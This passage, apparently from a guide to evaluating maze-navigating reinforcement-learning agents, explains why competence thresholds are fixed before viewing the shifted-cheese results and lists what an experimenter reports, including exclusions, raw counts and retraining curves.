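An experimenter who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can often choose the verdict too. Suppose a mouse counts as having kept its skill if its corner rate falls by no more than 10 points. In the original example, the drop is 15 points, or 4 if the experimenter leaves out the episodes that ended at the cheese, so the mouse passes only if those episodes are left out. Someone could also call the mouse in the mixed result competent because its 48 per cent is far above the 3 per cent it reached with its view upside down.

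The experimenter can set the threshold after the unshifted and upside-down runs but before looking at the run with moved cheese. The first two runs show what good and bad navigation look like in these mazes without giving away the result. One possible rule counts every touch of the cheese as a failure to reach the corner and has three outcomes:

- The agent has kept its skill if the whole interval for its corner rate is above 70 per cent.
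- It has lost its skill if the whole interval is below 20 per cent and it is not reliably reaching some other place.
- Any other result is mixed.

The original result passes because its interval starts at 74 per cent. The mixed result stays mixed, and the upside-down run counts as a loss of skill. The 70 and 20 per cent thresholds are judgement calls, so the experimenter should also report whether the verdict would change at, say, 60 or 80 per cent. If it would, the evidence is too close to the threshold for a firm verdict.

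### What to report

A reader who wants to check the verdict needs the following:

- The intended goal, the proxy and the competence threshold, with the date the experimenter fixed each one
- How the training and test levels differ, and how many test levels have an open route to each target
- The raw counts for every outcome in every condition, including deaths or "neither"
- Every exclusion, the reason for it, and the result without it
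- The time limit, and how the experimenter treated episodes that ended at the target by accident
- The number of trained agents, the result for each, and whether the intervals describe levels or agents
- Route lengths or another efficiency score, with the same score for a random policy
- The retraining curves for the original agent and a fresh one, or a plain statement that nobody has tested whether the agent could achieve the intended goal
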